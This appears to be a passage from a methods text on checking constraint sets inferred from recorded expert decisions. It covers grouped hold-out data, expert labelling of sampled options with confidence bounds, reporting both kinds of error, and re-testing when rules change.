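The analyst should first hold out some decisions, keeping related ones together. For example, *Expert-Guided Inverse Optimization for Convex Constraint Inference* uses synthetic treatment plans, and splitting them individually would put near-copies in both the training and test data. It is better to hold out all the plans derived from one patient. A held-out accepted decision outside the outer set is an error. One in the undecided region is not an error, but it shows that the inner set misses options people use.

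The next step is to label options that nobody chose. An expert can judge options drawn at random from the inner set, without knowing how the estimate labels them. If all of 59 such options are feasible, the analyst can be 95 percent confident that at most 5 percent of the inner set is infeasible. Lowering this limit to 1 percent requires 299 options. The analyst can also test options near the edge of the inner set and far from any recorded decision, where errors are more likely, but should exclude them when estimating the error rate because they aren't a random sample. If the bounds are supposed to be certain, a single confirmed error shows that a label or an assumption is false.

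The analyst should then report how often the estimate certifies infeasible options, how often it excludes feasible ones, and how much it leaves undecided. The two error rates can be far apart. For example, none of the 84 accepted treatment plans or the 21 rejected ones met all eight written dose guidelines. An estimate that required all eight would therefore certify none of the rejected plans but exclude all of the accepted ones.

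A single accuracy figure doesn't show how many errors are unsafe states labeled safe and how many are safe states labeled unsafe. Qiu and colleagues tested their method for choosing demonstrations on 2,500 states per constraint. For one constraint, its accuracy was 99.6 percent (about 11 errors), compared with 94.9 percent (about 127 errors) for randomly chosen demonstrations. The accompanying maps distinguish the two kinds of error. Qiu and colleagues call a safe state labeled unsafe a "false positive," but other researchers may use that term for the opposite error, so it is clearer to call the first "false infeasible" and the second "false feasible."

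The analyst should also drop or weaken one assumption at a time and list the options whose labels change. In the example, (1.5, 1) becomes undecided without convexity, and (3, 2) becomes undecided without a known objective. Removing records one at a time shows which labels depend on a single observation. The label of (1.5, 1) also depends on the decision (2, 1), so that record is worth rechecking.

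The analyst should repeat the test when the people, tasks or rules change. New accepted decisions can reveal that a limit has loosened, because some may fall outside the old outer set, but they may not reveal that a limit has tightened. If a new rule lowered the limit on x₁ from 2 to 1.5, every new decision could still lie in the old inner set, even though half of that set would now be infeasible. To detect the change, the analyst would need to see a rejection in that half, hear about the new rule, or ask an expert to judge a new sample.
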